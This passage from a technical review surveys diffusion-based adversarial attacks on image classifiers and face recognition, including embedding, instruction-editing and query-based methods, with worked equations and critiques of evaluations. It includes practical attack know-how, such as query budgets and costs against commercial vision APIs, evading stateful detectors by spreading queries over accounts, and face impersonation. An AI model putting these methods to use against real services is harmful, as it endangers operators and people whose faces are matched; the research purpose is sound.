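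Anyone can type words into a public image generator, but the other three require access to the diffusion model's internals. In their survey, Alotaibi and Ahmed similarly distinguish attacks that use a diffusion model's gradients from attacks that use the model only to produce the picture.

### Changing the embedding of one word

Stable Diffusion looks up a vector for each word of the prompt, called its token embedding. A text encoder then combines the vectors into the text embedding that guides denoising. Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SD-NAE*, changed only the vector for the class word and kept the initial noise $z$ fixed. For the prompt "A high-quality image of a cat", their search solves

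$$\min_{\hat e}\;L\bigl(F(G(z;\,E(e_0,\dots,\hat e,\dots,e_{K-1}))),\,y\bigr)+\lambda\,R(\hat e,e).$$

Here $e$ is the original vector for "cat", $\hat e$ is the altered one, $E$ is the text encoder, $G$ is the image generator and $F$ is the victim. In a targeted attack, $L$ is the cross-entropy for the wrong label $y$. The second term penalises distance from the original vector, so that the picture still shows a cat. Lin and colleagues found that $\lambda$ can often be zero if the search is short. Their optimiser moves each number in the vector by about 0.001 per round, so 20 rounds can shift it by only about 0.02.

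Lin and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with ten easily recognised classes, such as broccoli, gorilla and forklift, using 20 starting noises for each. ResNet-50 labelled all 200 starting pictures correctly. A run counted as a success if any picture along the way fooled ResNet-50 but still showed the right class in the researchers' judgement, and 43.5% of the runs succeeded. This is far below AdvDiff's rate on a ResNet-50, but that rate may include pictures that no longer showed the right class, which Lin and colleagues excluded.

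SD-NAE's search did not seem to make the generator's pictures look less natural. For broccoli, 8% of pictures looked unnatural before any attack (8 of 100), compared with 6% during the search (24 of 400). The altered pictures differ from the starting ones in colour, background, viewing angle and style, so SD-NAE makes a new picture of the class instead of adding a faint pattern to the old one.

Changing the whole text embedding succeeded in only 20% of runs, and changing the initial noise in 10%. Lin and colleagues suggest that changes to the text embedding spread over irrelevant words and padding, while the gradient for the noise weakens as it passes through the denoising steps. The low rate for noise may simply be because the noise changed too little. If Lin and colleagues kept the same learning rate, 20 rounds could move each noise value by only about 0.02, when the noise has a standard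 deviation of 1. Dou and colleagues' search allowed a shift five times as large and nearly always succeeded. The comparison therefore doesn't show that embeddings are a better target than noise.

Lin and colleagues began with 100 random ImageNet classes and dropped 75 of them because ResNet-50 mislabelled more than a tenth of the generated pictures in each, even without an attack. That left 25 classes. The small, low-resolution version of Stable Diffusion they used probably increased the errors, but NatADiff's results also suggest that ordinary generated pictures already cause many errors.

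A later attack, *Boosting Imperceptibility of Stable Diffusion-based Adversarial Examples Generation with Momentum* (2024), adds momentum to the same kind of search.

### Do text changes fool other classifiers?

Lin and colleagues tested only the classifier whose gradient they used. Chen and colleagues compared changes to the text with changes to the latent in a transfer attack, using Inception v3 as the surrogate. Their text version of DiffAttack starts from the surrogate's two most likely labels for a photograph. It inverts the photograph using the first label as the prompt, swaps in the second, and adjusts the second label's embedding until the surrogate outputs that label.

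The table gives the accuracy after each attack, in percent. The last row is for a version of the latent attack that uses a soft mask to keep the change mostly within the object.

| What changes | Surrogate | Ten other classifiers | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80.5 | 89.4 | 57.8 |
| Text embedding | 13.4 | 80.1 | 58.8 |
| Latent | 13.9 | 65.4 | 62.3 |
| Latent, with soft mask | 18.4 | 76.5 | 58.8 |

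The text and latent attacks fool the surrogate about equally, but the text attack lowers the other classifiers' accuracy by only 9 points, compared with 24 for the latent attack. Chen and colleagues explain that text works at a higher level, giving more realistic pictures but little control over any one area.

That explanation is plausible, but the test doesn't separate it from other possible causes. The text attack targets one particular label, and the latent attack also did 5 points worse when it had to favour the second most likely label. The text attack lacks the attention loss, which adds about one point. The new text also acts only on the last quarter of denoising, after the layout is settled.

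The text attack also changed the photographs less. The masked latent attack has the same FID as the text attack, 58.8, and leads it on the other classifiers by under 4 points instead of nearly 15. The smaller change to the picture may therefore explain most of the apparent weakness of text. APA's text version supports this reading, since it transferred slightly better from ResNet-50 than ACA did.

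### Chest X-rays

Preserving the correct label is harder in medical images, because a small change in the lungs can be a real sign of disease. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (Pal, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) puts a learnable placeholder word into the prompt "chest X-ray image of … pathology" and trains the text encoder against a disease classifier, keeping the diffusion model and the classifier fixed. *Prompt2Perturb (P2P)*, an earlier attack on breast ultrasound, also learns text embeddings, and limits the optimisation to the early denoising steps to save time.

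The X-ray attack encodes a radiograph as a latent, adds noise, and decodes the clean-image estimate as the final image. The text embedding affects only the predicted noise, so the noise level determines how much the text can change the image. If the text changes the predicted noise by 0.1, the clean latent changes by 0.075 at $\bar\alpha_t=0.64$ and by 0.133 at $\bar\alpha_t=0.36$. The attack needs no gradient through a chain of denoising steps. Among the altered images that succeed, it keeps the one with the smallest squared pixel distance from the original.

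Pal and colleagues measured the attack's effect with AUROC, the probability that a classifier gives a random diseased case a higher score than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, the attack lowered AUROC from 0.79 to 0.39 on a DenseNet, from 0.76 to 0.56 on a ResNet and from 0.68 to 0.40 on an EfficientNet. With 15 disease labels at once, the three classifiers' AUROC fell from about 0.8 to between 0.44 and 0.49.

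The text attack beat all three pixel attacks in every test, but this is weak evidence that text attacks are stronger than pixel attacks. The pixel attacks were surprisingly ineffective. PGD lowered the ResNet's AUROC for atelectasis only from 0.756 to 0.745, although it usually defeats an undefended classifier completely when it has the gradients. The text attack's figures are also puzzling, because Pal and colleagues write that they kept only successful images for evaluation. On the classifier under attack, every diseased image would then score below 0.5 and every healthy one above it, which gives an AUROC of 0. The evaluation may have used different classifiers from the attack, or included failed attempts.

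The most useful result comes from a clinician, whose reading stayed the same for 95.9% of the images in the atelectasis test but only 73.8% in the test with many diseases. About a quarter of the images in the second test may therefore have changed in a medically important way, and a classifier that changed its answer on them might have been right. Some of the changed readings could instead reflect ordinary variation between two readings of the same radiograph. Pal and colleagues recommend repeating the check with several radiologists and measuring how well they agree.

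Smoothing and JPEG compression hardly helped the classifier. In the test with many diseases, smoothing raised AUROC from 0.444 to 0.458, and JPEG compression raised it to 0.465. Training on a set with 75% adversarial images raised it to 0.536, still far below the 0.799 on clean images.

### Editing a photograph by instruction

Liu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Instruct2Attack*, began with InstructPix2Pix, a diffusion model that edits a photograph according to a written instruction. It makes three noise predictions at each step: $\epsilon_\emptyset$ with neither input, $\epsilon_I$ with the photograph, and $\epsilon_{I,L}$ with the photograph and the instruction. The attack inserts two maps, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, into the usual guidance formula:

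$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\emptyset+s_I\,\alpha\odot(\epsilon_I-\epsilon_\emptyset)+s_T\,\beta\odot(\epsilon_{I,L}-\epsilon_I).$$

The scales are $s_I=1.5$ for the photograph and $s_T=7.5$ for the instruction. Each map has one entry for each of the latent's 4,096 values. Entries must stay between 0 and 1, and all start at 1, which gives an ordinary edit.

Suppose the three predictions for one value are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.64. The ordinary edit uses $0.50+1.5\times0.10+7.5\times0.04=0.95$. If the attack lowers $\beta$ to 0.5 at that position, the result is 0.80. For the instruction "make it in snow", this would mean less snow there. Lowering $\alpha$ instead makes the result depend less on the photograph. The attack can weaken either kind of guidance at some positions, but it cannot strengthen or reverse it.

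The search raises the victim's cross-entropy for the true label and allows an LPIPS distance of up to 0.3 from the photograph. Each 0.01 beyond that limit subtracts 1 point from the score, so exceeding it by 0.02 would cancel the gain from lowering the victim's confidence in the true label from 0.9 to 0.12. The search runs for up to 200 rounds. If the picture is still over the limit, a final step adjusts $s_I$ and $s_T$.

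Liu and colleagues tested Instruct2Attack on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with five instructions each. Four were the same for every photograph: night, snow, a sketch and a vintage photo. GPT-4 wrote the fifth from a caption of the photograph, after reading 50 examples. On an undefended ResNet-50, Instruct2Attack lowered accuracy from 76.5% to 2.1%, while PGD lowered it to 0%. Instruct2Attack was the stronger attack on defended models. For example, an adversarially trained Swin-L kept 59.6% accuracy under AutoAttack with a pixel budget of 4/255, but only 5.0% under Instruct2Attack.

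That gap reflects the budgets as much as the attacks. Adversarial training prepares a classifier for small pixel changes, and turning day into night is a large change. The drop from the accuracy on unedited photographs also combines the effect of the edit itself with that of the search for $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

DiffPure gave some protection, leaving Swin-L with 55.2% accuracy. When Liu and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 and DiffPure together, on 200 photographs with the snow instruction, accuracy fell from 52.5% to 9.0%. PGD with the same access to the defense left accuracy at 56.0%, so purification evidently removes grainy noise much better than it removes snow.

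Liu and colleagues compared how well Instruct2Attack and StAdv, which slightly warps the picture, transfer from one classifier to another. Between undefended classifiers, StAdv was a little stronger, leaving an average accuracy of 54.7%, compared with 57.2% for Instruct2Attack. Between adversarially trained classifiers, Instruct2Attack was stronger, leaving 39.9%, compared with 60.8% for StAdv. Those classifiers average 71% on clean photographs, so Instruct2Attack lowered their accuracy by about 31 points and StAdv by about 10.

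### Attributes inside the network

The network in a typical diffusion model compresses each noisy latent into a small grid of features and then expands it again. The features in the middle describe broad properties of the picture better than fine detail. If $h_t$ stands for these features at step $t$, and $d_{k,t}$ for a direction that changes attribute $k$, an edit has the general form

$$h_t'=h_t+\sum_k w_k\,d_{k,t}.$$

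*SemDiff* (2025) attacks in this space by adjusting the weights $w_k$ of several attributes together until the victim classifier mislabels the image. With ten attributes, the search sets ten weights, compared with 16,384 values for a full Stable Diffusion latent. Limiting the size of the weights keeps the edit moderate.

In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023) had already proposed attacks that alter attributes such as colour and context, reasoning that a well-trained diffusion model's latent space contains semantic information.

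This kind of attack is easier to interpret than a change to the latent, because the weights show which attributes mattered. But it can only find errors that the available attributes can cause. Keeping an attribute's weight small preserves the image's true label only if the attribute doesn't define that label. For example, a slight change to a smile won't alter the true label if the classifier identifies animals, but it might if the classifier detects smiles.

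### Searching for the words

An attacker who searches over words needs no access to the inside of the image model. Song, Go and Jung (2026), in *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models*, search for written editing instructions and see only the victim's confidence scores. Their method, ASA, uses Gemma 4, a language model that can interpret images, to write the instructions, and the diffusion model FLUX.2 to carry them out. Each instruction $p$ gets the score

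$$J(p)=\max_{c\neq y}F_c(x_p)-F_y(x_p),$$

where $x_p$ is the edited photograph, $y$ is its true label and $F_c$ is the victim's confidence in label $c$. A positive score means that the victim is wrong.

1. Gemma proposes three instructions, one each for the background, the weather, and the object's material or colour. ASA edits the photograph with each and queries the victim.
2. ASA takes the instruction with the highest score and adds the others one at a time, keeping each addition only if the score rises.
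3. If the victim is wrong, Gemma compares the original and edited pictures and checks that the main object is still there and that the edit looks plausible.
4. Otherwise, Gemma sees which instructions did better or worse and proposes three more. The search stops after 100 queries.

For example, suppose fog scores −0.10, a snowy field −0.30 and wet fur −0.45 for a photograph of a dog. ASA starts with fog. If fog and the snowy field together score −0.05, it keeps both. If adding wet fur then raises the score to 0.08, the attack has succeeded in five queries.

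Dongsu Song and colleagues report success rates for ASA from 77.9% on MambaVision to 97.7% on an adversarially trained Inception v3. Successful attacks took 6 to 15 queries on average. The best earlier query attack in the comparison, MCGAttack, succeeded 82.6% of the time on ResNet-50 but only 23.8% on Swin, where ASA reached 89.3%. But most earlier methods limit how much they change the pixels, while ASA may replace the whole background.

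The edited pictures also fool classifiers that ASA never queried. Pictures made against Swin fooled ten other classifiers 52.6% of the time on average, less often than those from DiffAttack (55.3%) or ACA (60.3%). This is further evidence that text can produce errors that transfer, at least when the text can change the whole scene.

Dongsu Song and colleagues then reused the instructions on 21,500 new photographs, 50 from each of 430 classes, without searching again. Instructions found with Swin led to errors on 43.4% of the photographs, averaged over eleven classifiers. This figure seems to include photographs that a classifier would have mislabelled anyway. Swin-B mislabelled 18% of unaltered ImageNet photographs in Liu and colleagues' tests. Instructions found without structured guidance, feedback or combination led to 31.1% errors, so the full search added about 12 percentage points.

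The reused instructions caused more errors on ResNet-50 (49.5%) than on Swin itself (36.7%), so they seem to describe scenes that are hard for classifiers in general, especially weaker ones, rather than scenes that are hard only for Swin.

### When a new description changes the correct label

Text can add or replace whole objects, so an attack through text can easily change an image's correct label. The instructions GPT-4 wrote for Instruct2Attack were supposed to preserve each object's category. One of them, for a photograph of a crib, was "Add a teddy bear." Teddy bear is an ImageNet class, so if the classifier outputs "teddy bear" for the edited image, the test counts an error even though the image contains one.

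Between 0.9% and 6.5% of ASA's instructions name an ImageNet class. If the victim classifier outputs that class, Dongsu Song and colleagues count the attack as a failure. This rule doesn't cover classes that an instruction implies without naming. For example, an instruction to show a dog "by the ocean" gives a picture that also contains a seashore, another ImageNet class. Colour changes can be worse because they may alter the object itself. A red fox with white fur in a snowy field looks like an Arctic fox, which has its own ImageNet label. Gemma's check may catch some of these cases, but Gemma also wrote the instructions, so a check by people would be stronger evidence.

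Descriptions can also be vaguer than the classifier's labels. *Exploring Semantic-constrained Adversarial Example with Instruction Uncertainty Reduction* (2025) proposes using the label taxonomy to decide what counts as an error. If the prompt asks only for "a dog", for example, any breed is correct, and an attack succeeds only if the classifier's answer is not a dog. Changing the answer from beagle to husky would not count. This rule would also remove many of the easy confusions between breeds that inflate NatADiff's results with similarity targeting.

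Changing embeddings can cause a less visible version of the same problem. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (2023) describes a search much like SD-NAE's, but aims to make the image generator fail. It adds one learnable token after the class name in "A photo of a …" and adjusts the token's embedding by gradient, keeping each number between −2.5 and 2.5. If the generator stops drawing the named class, a classifier that gives a different label is correct. The classifier's confidence in the named class can fall either for this reason or because an attack on the classifier succeeded, so the score alone is not enough to tell which happened. SD-NAE reduces the risk by staying within about 0.02 of the original embedding, but Lin and colleagues still had to look at the pictures to know whether the generator or the classifier had failed.

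## What can an attacker do without the victim's gradients?

A company that sells image classification online normally keeps its network's parameters private, so an attacker has to use a transfer attack or queries. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) distinguishes score-based query attacks, in which the classifier's answers include probabilities, from decision-based ones, in which the classifier returns only a label. Score-based attacks are generally stronger and harder to defend against.

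Most diffusion attacks without access to the victim have relied on transfer. In November 2026, Chen, Cheng and colleagues instead used score-based queries during denoising.

### Why the choice of surrogate matters

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a simple formula for small changes. Let $g$ be the gradient of the victim's loss and $\hat g$ the gradient of the surrogate's. An attacker who moves the picture a distance $\varepsilon$ along $\hat g$ raises the victim's loss by about

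$$\Delta\ell=\varepsilon\,\frac{\hat g^{\top}g}{\lVert\hat g\rVert}=\varepsilon\,\lVert g\rVert\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. With the victim's own gradient, the cosine is 1.

Suppose the victim gives the true label a probability of 0.9, its gradient has length 4, and $\varepsilon=0.5$. Following the victim's own gradient raises the loss by 2.0, which lowers the probability to 0.12. Following the gradient of a surrogate with a cosine of 0.3 raises the loss by only 0.6, which lowers the probability to 0.49, so the true label may still come first. The formula also shows that, for any given surrogate, a victim with a larger gradient is easier to fool. But it assumes that the loss is nearly linear over the change, which is doubtful for diffusion attacks that change whole textures, so it is more useful for explaining a tendency than for predicting a success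 rate.

Similar architectures tend to have similar gradients. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) used a pixel attack with a budget of 16/255 to make images with small surrogate models, then tested them on larger networks. Images made with DenseNet-121 reduced accuracy to 8.5% on the larger DenseNet-201, but only to 53.1% on the transformer ViT-B. Images made with a tiny transformer reduced ViT-B's accuracy to 33.9%.

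Attacks also worked better when the surrogates were adversarially trained. Adversarially trained victims, which labelled 64.3% of the unaltered pictures correctly, averaged 48.1% accuracy against attacks using ordinary surrogates and 13.2% against attacks using adversarially trained ones. For ordinary victims, accuracy was 32.9% and 26.6% respectively. Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained surrogates rely on an object's shape and parts, which other networks also use, instead of fine texture. The adversarial training used a budget of only 2/255, an eighth of the attack's, so it gave the victims little protection against changes as large as the attack's.

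An attacker who knows nothing about the victim can combine several surrogate models. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, found that transfer keeps improving as surrogates are added, and reached success rates above 90% even on the proprietary model GPT-4o. However, according to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), a convenient surrogate can make an attack look more transferable than it is.

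### Estimating a direction from probabilities

The guided denoising step needs the gradient of the log-probability of a wrong label. Chen, Cheng and colleagues estimate it from queries. Their score is $S(x)=\log p_f(y_a\mid x)$, where $y_a$ is the victim's runner-up label as long as the victim is right, and its top label once it is wrong. The most effective of the six search methods they tried, ZOsignSGD, shifts the latent $x$ slightly in $q$ random directions $u_k$ and measures how much the score changes:

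$$\hat g=\frac{1}{q\,\eta}\sum_{k=1}^{q}\bigl[S(x+\eta u_k)-S(x)\bigr]\,u_k.$$

For each query, the decoder turns the shifted latent into a picture for the victim to classify.

Suppose the latent has only two values, there are two random directions, and $\eta=0.05$, the value used in the experiments. The victim assigns the runner-up class a probability of 0.20, so the score is −1.609.

- A shift along $u_1=(0.8,-0.5)$ raises the probability to 0.22. The score rises by 0.095, or 1.91 per unit of shift.
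- A shift along $u_2=(-1.2,0.4)$ lowers the probability to 0.19. The score falls by 0.051, or 1.03 per unit.
- The estimate is $\tfrac12\bigl[1.91\,u_1-1.03\,u_2\bigr]=(1.38,-0.68)$.

The attack uses only the signs, so it raises the first value by 0.05 and lowers the second by 0.05. This update takes three queries, including the one at the unshifted latent.

In practice, an estimated gradient is only weakly aligned with the true one. If the attacker estimates it from 30 directions in a latent of 3,136 values, its cosine with the true gradient is typically about $\sqrt{30/3136}$, or 0.1. With 30 directions in the same picture's 150,528 pixel values, the cosine would be 0.014, so searching the latent gives a better direction for the same number of queries.

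Earlier attacks on pixels needed far more queries. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) used a similar gradient estimate against Inception v3 and needed a median of 11,550 queries per image. Its task was harder, because the attack had to produce one particular wrong label while keeping pixel changes within a set limit, so working in the latent space accounts for only part of the difference.

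### A search at every denoising step

The attack starts like DiffAttack, with the same 5 inverted steps out of 20 and the same adjusted empty prompt. It then alternates between searching and denoising:

1. Search around the inverted latent with at most $Q$ queries, moving no value by more than 0.1.
2. Take one denoising step, with classifier-free guidance toward the true class.
3. Search around the new latent, again with at most $Q$ queries and a limit of 0.1.
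4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the latent is fully denoised, then decode it.

With $T$ denoising steps there are $T+1$ searches of at most $Q$ queries each, so a picture takes at most $(T+1)Q$ queries. For $T=5$ and $Q=120$, that is $6\times120=720$. A search ends early if the victim mislabels the current picture, so the average number of queries can be lower.

With $Q=60$, ZOsignSGD makes two updates of 0.05 per search, just enough to reach the limit of 0.1. Doubling the queries lets the attack correct its direction but not move past that limit. This fits the results, where average accuracy over eleven victims fell from 21.3% to 12.1% while FID barely changed, from 59.4 to 59.6.

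Chen, Cheng and colleagues also tested whether spreading the queries over the denoising steps helps. For comparison, they spent all 360 queries on the inverted latent, denoising it completely each time. This left ResNet-50 with 34.5% accuracy, compared with 21.8% for the alternating attack, but the alternating attack gets a new allowance of 0.1 in every search. With a limit of 0.15, the comparison version reduced accuracy to 20.9% with an FID of 58.9, about the same as a run of the alternating attack that reached 21.6% and 59.8. Alternating therefore mainly saves time, taking less than a quarter as long.

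The researchers credit the remaining denoising steps with turning each change into natural image content. That explanation cannot apply to the last search, which changes a latent that is already clean, much as LTA does, so no denoising steps remain. The paper doesn't test that last search alone. With one inverted step instead of five, average accuracy on ResNet-50 and ViT-B was 45.8% instead of 22.4%, but the attack also had 120 queries instead of 360.

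The attack's success depends heavily on the search method. Methods that change every latent value in each query left accuracy between 12.1% and 16.7% with 720 queries. Square Attack, which changes one square patch at a time, left it at 24.1%, and SimBA, which changes one value at a time, left it at 70.8%. With 120 queries per search, SimBA can try at most 120 of the 3,136 latent values. Pixel attacks that work on one location at a time are limited in the same way. *GreedyPixel* (2025) gives an example in which 20,000 queries allow changes to only 2,500 of an image's 50,176 pixels.

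### Steering toward the runner-up class

Classifier-free guidance toward the true class works against the search, because each denoising step can undo part of the change the search makes. This effect was strong in a toy example in the paper's supplement, which uses points in a plane instead of images. The query search alone fooled the victim in 10% of runs, compared with 29% for a transfer attack. Adding guidance toward the runner-up class raised the search's rate to 100%.

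For pictures, this guidance adds one term to the noise prediction:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\emptyset)+w\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid y)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\emptyset)\bigr]+s\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid y_a)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t\mid\emptyset)\bigr].$$

Here $w=2.5$, $y$ is the true class and $y_a$ is the runner-up, which the attacker finds with one query per step. Suppose the diffusion model predicts noise of 0.70 with the empty prompt, 0.74 with the true class and 0.66 with the runner-up. Ordinary guidance gives $0.70+2.5\times0.04=0.80$, and the new term, with $s=1.5$, lowers this to 0.74. Five extra queries per picture are enough because the diffusion model supplies the direction.

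Chen, Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that strong guidance can introduce features of the runner-up class into the picture. At $s=2.5$, the runner-up has as much weight as the true class. When they used the guidance at $s=1.5$ without the latent search, ResNet-50 still labelled 85.2% of the pictures correctly, so the guidance alone seldom turned a picture into another class. They did not repeat this test at $s=2.5$. The runner-up is also likely to be similar to the true class, and the paper's automatic measures of image quality would not detect a flipped label.

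### Searching near the original prompt

In the second addition, the attacker looks for a small change to the prompt's embedding instead of naming another class. At each denoising step, the attacker tries 60 random changes to the embedding, decodes the clean-image estimate for each, and queries the victim with it. The same finite-difference formula gives a direction, and the attacker moves every number in the embedding by a small fixed amount, according to the sign of the matching entry in that direction. Including the query for the unchanged prompt, this takes 61 queries per step, or 305 per picture.

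The table shows the benefits and drawbacks of the two additions when used with ZOsignSGD. Accuracy is the average over eleven victims, in percent, and lower accuracy means a stronger attack. For unaltered photographs, accuracy is 89.4% and FID is 57.8.

| Attack | Maximum queries | Accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent search | 360 | 21.3 | 59.4 |
| With runner-up guidance, $s=1.5$ | 365 | 14.6 | 62.8 |
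| With runner-up guidance, $s=2.5$ | 365 | 11.7 | 67.5 |
| With embedding search | 665 | 15.4 | 60.1 |
| Latent search, twice the queries | 720 | 12.1 | 59.6 |
| Twice the queries and runner-up guidance, $s=1.5$ | 725 | 7.9 | 63.0 |
| Twice the queries and runner-up guidance, $s=2.5$ | 725 | 6.1 | 67.4 |

Runner-up guidance is a good choice for an attacker with few queries, although it lowers image quality. The embedding search preserves quality better but is harder to justify, because with 55 more queries the plain latent search is stronger and has a slightly lower FID. The embedding search does help some weaker methods. With SimBA, it lowered accuracy to 55.0%, compared with 70.8% when the extra queries were used to search the latent.

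With both additions and 670 queries, the attack reduced accuracy to 9.6% on ResNet-50 and 14.1% on ViT-B, with an FID of about 64. The plain search with 720 queries reduced accuracy to 10.3% and 13.1%, with a lower FID, so combining the additions has no clear advantage at around 700 queries.

### Queries against transfer

The strongest transfer attack in the comparison, the full-gradient version of APA, reduced the victims' average accuracy to 17.7% with an FID of 72.0. The plain query search with 720 queries reduced it to 12.1% with an FID of 59.6. This lead in accuracy is unlikely to be chance, since the query attack's average varied by only about 0.3 points between random seeds. The query attack beat APA on ten of the eleven victims and was slightly behind on the transformer Swin-B. Nearly half of the gap comes from the two MLP-Mixers, and without them the lead shrinks from 5.5 to 3.6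 points.

The improvement in image quality is clearer. The query attack's pictures had an LPIPS distance of 0.107 from the originals, compared with 0.220 for APA's.

These results don't show that querying is always better, because the transfer attacker gets no feedback from the victim and its published figure averages over all the surrogates, including poor ones. In its original tests, APA with ResNet-50 as the surrogate fooled nine other classifiers 88.0% of the time, which would leave about the same accuracy as the query attack. The victims and set-up were different, but the result suggests that a well-chosen surrogate could close much of the gap. A fairer test would also give the transfer attacker 720 queries, so that it could try images made with several surrogates and keep one that works.

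On four adversarially trained classifiers, the plain query search reduced accuracy to 9.6% and APA reduced it to 16.5%. Adding runner-up guidance at $s=2.5$ to the query search reduced accuracy to 5.5%. The transfer attacks here used only ordinary surrogates, and the results of Awad and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained ones might have done better.

With white-box access to ResNet-50's gradient, APA fooled the classifier 99.7% of the time. The query attack left ResNet-50 with 10.3% accuracy, so 720 queries recovered most but not all of the advantage of having the gradient.

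### When the victim returns only a label

An attacker who sees only the victim's predicted labels, not its probabilities, cannot tell whether a small change helped unless the label changes. Chen, Cheng and colleagues tested this case with Latent-HSJA, which starts from a picture of another class and moves along the victim's decision boundary toward the original photograph. With 360 queries, it left ResNet-50 with 37.9% accuracy, compared with 20.8% for the score-based search. The attack was weaker with 7,200 queries, leaving accuracy at 45.2%.

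Latent-HSJA uses extra queries to bring the picture closer to the original, which leaves it right at the classifier's decision boundary. Rounding the colours to save the file then often restores the correct label. An attacker could avoid this by stopping a little past the boundary, so these failures make label-only attacks look weaker than they are.

A different method does much better. Wang and Cullina (2026), in *Decision-Only Adversarial Editing with Diffusion Models*, present AdvDiffEdit, which works as follows:

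1. Add noise to the photograph's latent, starting at 30% of the noise schedule. Try up to 50 random noise arrays, decode the clean-image estimate for each, and keep the first one that the victim mislabels.
2. Change that noise slightly at random, keeping a change only if the victim is still wrong and the picture moves closer to the original.
3. Denoise completely and query the victim again. If the victim is now right, repeat from the new picture with less noise.

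If no noise array works in step 1, the attack tries again with more noise. With about 1,000 queries, it fooled ResNet-50 96.8% of the time, measured on the saved pictures. Those pictures also fooled three other classifiers 59.5% of the time on average, close to DiffAttack's 61.7% in the same test.

The drawback is that the attack changes the image a lot. Without the refinement in step 2, only 5.6% of attacks succeeded when Wang and Cullina capped the noise at 30% of the schedule, compared with 97.3% at 60%. DiffAttack lost the structure of its images when it inverted them halfway, so the high success rate at 60% may come partly from images that no longer clearly show the original object. Wang and Cullina's attack also had a higher FID than DiffAttack, 68.2 compared with 62.2.

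### What a real service allows

A budget of 720 queries is practical on some commercial services. Google Cloud lists a quota of 1,800 label-detection requests per minute, so one picture would take 24 seconds if the attacker could use the full quota. *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) reports a limit of 20 requests per minute on the free tier of Microsoft's Azure Face, where 720 queries would take 36 minutes. Money is a minor obstacle for a single picture. Ilyas and colleagues cite a 2018 price of $2.40 per 1,000 requests at Clarifai, so 720 queries would cost about $1.73.

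Hiding probabilities can increase the number of queries much more. In 2018 tests by Ilyas and colleagues, the median was 11,550 queries with all the probabilities, 49,624 with only the top label's probability, and 2.7 million with only the top label. The score-based diffusion attack needs the victim's two most probable labels and the runner-up's probability. In principle, a service that returns scores for its top few labels reveals enough for this attack, but one that returns only labels does not. AdvDiffEdit's 1,000 queries suggest that hiding the scores now offers less protection than the 2018 figures imply, at least when the attacker accepts any wrong label and visible changes to the picture.

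A service can also look for suspicious sequences of queries, since an attacker's trial pictures resemble one another. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes a detector that identified attacks on ImageNet pictures after 45 queries on average. By comparison, a 720-query diffusion attack uses 120 queries in its first search. The detector's tests covered pixel attacks, but it might also catch diffusion attacks, since pictures decoded from slightly shifted latents are very similar too, unless the attacker spreads the queries over many accounts.

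## How are diffusion models used against face recognition?

A face recognition system uses a neural network to turn each photograph into an embedding, a list of usually several hundred numbers. Training brings the embeddings of photographs of the same person close together. The system accepts two photographs as a match if their embeddings are more similar than a set threshold. It has no fixed list of labels, so an operator can add someone by storing a photograph, without retraining the network.

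An attacker can aim for impersonation, where the system matches an altered photograph of Alice to Bob, or avoidance, which many papers call dodging, where the system no longer matches it to Alice's other photographs. Either way, people must still see Alice. If her face visibly turns into Bob's, the system is right to match it to Bob and the attack has failed, just as an attack on a classifier fails when it changes the image's true label.

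### One comparison, worked through

The usual measure is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u^{\top}v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The operator sets the threshold from a false acceptance rate, the share of pairs of different people that the system wrongly matches. Most papers use a rate of 1% and the same four public recognition networks. For these, Decheng Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adv-Diffusion*, list thresholds of 0.167 (IR152), 0.241 (IRSE50), 0.302 (MobileFace) and 0.409 (FaceNet).

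Suppose embeddings had only two numbers and the threshold were 0.241. Alice's stored photograph is at $(4,-3)$ and Bob's at $(3,4)$.

- A new, unaltered photograph of Alice is at $(4,-2)$. Its similarity is 0.98 to Alice and 0.18 to Bob, so it matches only Alice.
- An attack moves it to $(4,-1)$. Its similarity to Bob is now $(12-4)/(5\times4.12)=0.39$, so the impersonation succeeds. But its similarity to Alice is still 0.92.
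- To avoid matching Alice, the photograph must move much further. At $(1,1)$, its similarity to her is 0.14.

A higher threshold makes impersonation harder and avoidance easier.

### Testing systems and protecting photographs

Researchers use the same methods for two purposes. Decheng Liu and colleagues present theirs as an attack on recognition systems, a way to find out how easily someone could pass as another person. Jiang Liu, Lau and Chellappa (2023), in *DiffProtect*, and Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffAM*, want to protect people who post photographs online from companies that match faces without consent. Ahmadieh and Karimian (2026), in *DiffAttack*, name both purposes. (Their method is unrelated to the 2023 DiffAttack.)

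All four papers measure success by impersonation, which suits a security test but is a poor measure of privacy. The second photograph in the example counts as a success, although a tracker would still find Alice and would even rank her above Bob. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) cites earlier work that found in practice that a successful impersonation does not guarantee that the photograph avoids a match with its owner.

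### Repainting around the face

Adv-Diffusion keeps the eyes, nose and mouth from the original photograph and makes most of its changes in the hair, ears and background. People recognise someone mainly by the centre of the face, but a recognition network also responds to the area around it.

A face-parsing network first separates the two regions. The attacker adds noise to the photograph's latent and denoises it with a version of Stable Diffusion built for inpainting, which fills in missing parts of a picture. The inpainting model receives the central face as a condition and regenerates the rest. After each denoising step, the attacker adds a push toward the target person:

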